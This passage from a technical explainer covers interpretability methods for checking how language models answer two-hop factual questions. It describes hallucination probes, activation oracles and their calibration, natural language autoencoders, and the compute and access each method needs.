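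The probes may also measure something other than whether the writer knew the fact. A probe trained on one model worked nearly as well when that model read text written by another, with an AUROC usually 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probe had no access to the writer's hidden states in that test, so it could only detect whether the claim fit what the reading model had learned, or whether the text looked invented. This is useful for finding errors, but it is weak evidence about how the writer produced them.

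The researchers also tried stopping Llama 3.3 70B when a probe score became too high. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

### Models that describe hidden states

Another option is to train a model to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, call such a model an activation oracle. They add the direction of the target model's state *v* to the oracle's own state *h* at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

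$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The observer could insert the hidden state from "born" into the oracle and ask, "Which US state is this about?" The closest test used models fine-tuned on 100 invented people with randomly assigned attributes. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to name an attribute, such as the person's favourite food. Open models reached about 14% accuracy and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The open models answered over 80% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Asking a model is therefore a much better way to learn what it will answer about a person than reading its hidden state with an oracle.

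Like Patchscopes, oracles can add knowledge of their own. If the target model wrongly uses Illinois as Obama's birth state, an oracle asked for that state may identify Obama from the hidden state and answer "Hawaii" from its own knowledge, hiding the error. Li and colleagues found that a model given only the original text answered questions about well-known subjects as accurately as a trained describer given the hidden states. Both averaged 64% in Llama 3.1 8B. Correct answers to such questions don't show that the describer extracted anything from the hidden states beyond the subject's name.

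They also trained a target model on people whose attributes did not fit the usual associations with their names. The describer's answers matched those associations more closely than they matched what the target had learned. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) identifies the same problem in other describers trained to answer questions. A better control for bridge entities would use cases where the target and the describer give different answers when asked directly.

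An oracle's confidence can help exclude bad readings. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The best method was to give the oracle all 20 possible words and compare the probabilities it assigned to them. This would suit a question about US states, which has only 50 possible bridge entities.

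When the oracle had to answer freely, the most reliable measure of its confidence was agreement among 20 sampled answers. Its own confidence ratings were uninformative. In one case, it reported 100% confidence in both the right word and a wrong one, while agreement gave 75% for the right word and 10% for the wrong one. One oracle was right 41% of the time with states from a layer three quarters of the way through the target model, but only 6% of the time with states from the halfway layer. Even a well-calibrated oracle can only estimate how likely the model's state is to contain Illinois, which isn't evidence of where Obama was born.

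According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle trained further on the models under study can become unable to report particular concepts. If the oracle never mentions Illinois, the observer should check whether it can report Illinois from a sentence that names the state.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid asking a question at all. One model describes a hidden state *h* in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Training reduces the reconstruction error:

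$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - R(D(h)) \rVert^2$$

Here *D* produces the description and *R* the reconstruction. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the states, but the descriptions often contained false details, such as a historical source that the text never mentioned. Specific claims were less reliable than broad themes, which is a problem here because naming a bridge entity is a specific claim. A description of the model's state at "Obama" could mention Illinois just because it fits the theme. Claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

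The method offers another way to swap a bridge entity. The researchers took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's state while it was writing a rhyme, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and made matching edits throughout. They reconstructed the state from both the original and edited descriptions, then added the difference to the original state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Someone could change Illinois to Texas in the same way, but nobody has reported doing this for two-hop questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other methods.

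### Cost and access

Asking each hop separately works with any model that answers questions, even a closed one. Editing a written bridge entity works if the interface allows it. The other four tests require access to hidden states, and blocking attention or swapping a state also requires control over the computation. Outsiders can run these four tests on open models, but for closed models they depend on the developer. Anthropic, for example, examined Claude Opus 4.6 with its own describers before release.

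Testing one question takes a modest amount of computation. Ten wordings of each hop make 20 short prompts, and ten wordings for each of 20 invented people add 200 more. Decoding two tokens at every layer of a 32-layer model takes 64 short continuations if the observer copies each state into one fixed layer, or 2,048 if they try every layer. Blocking and swapping add perhaps a few dozen runs. Reading recognition features takes little computation if someone has already trained a sparse autoencoder for the model, but training one is a separate project.

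Describers and detectors take more resources to set up. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, to train an oracle for Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. For Obeso and colleagues, the most demanding step was labelling long answers with web searches. They published the labels, and a probe for one model did almost as well when trained on another model's labelled text, so later users may not have to repeat the labelling.

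An observer who only needs to know whether the answer is true should first ask the model for the bridging fact and look it up. For a fact such as a famous person's birthplace, this takes less effort than the internal tests. Those tests are worth the extra work when no reliable source covers the fact, or when the observer needs to know how the model reached its answer.
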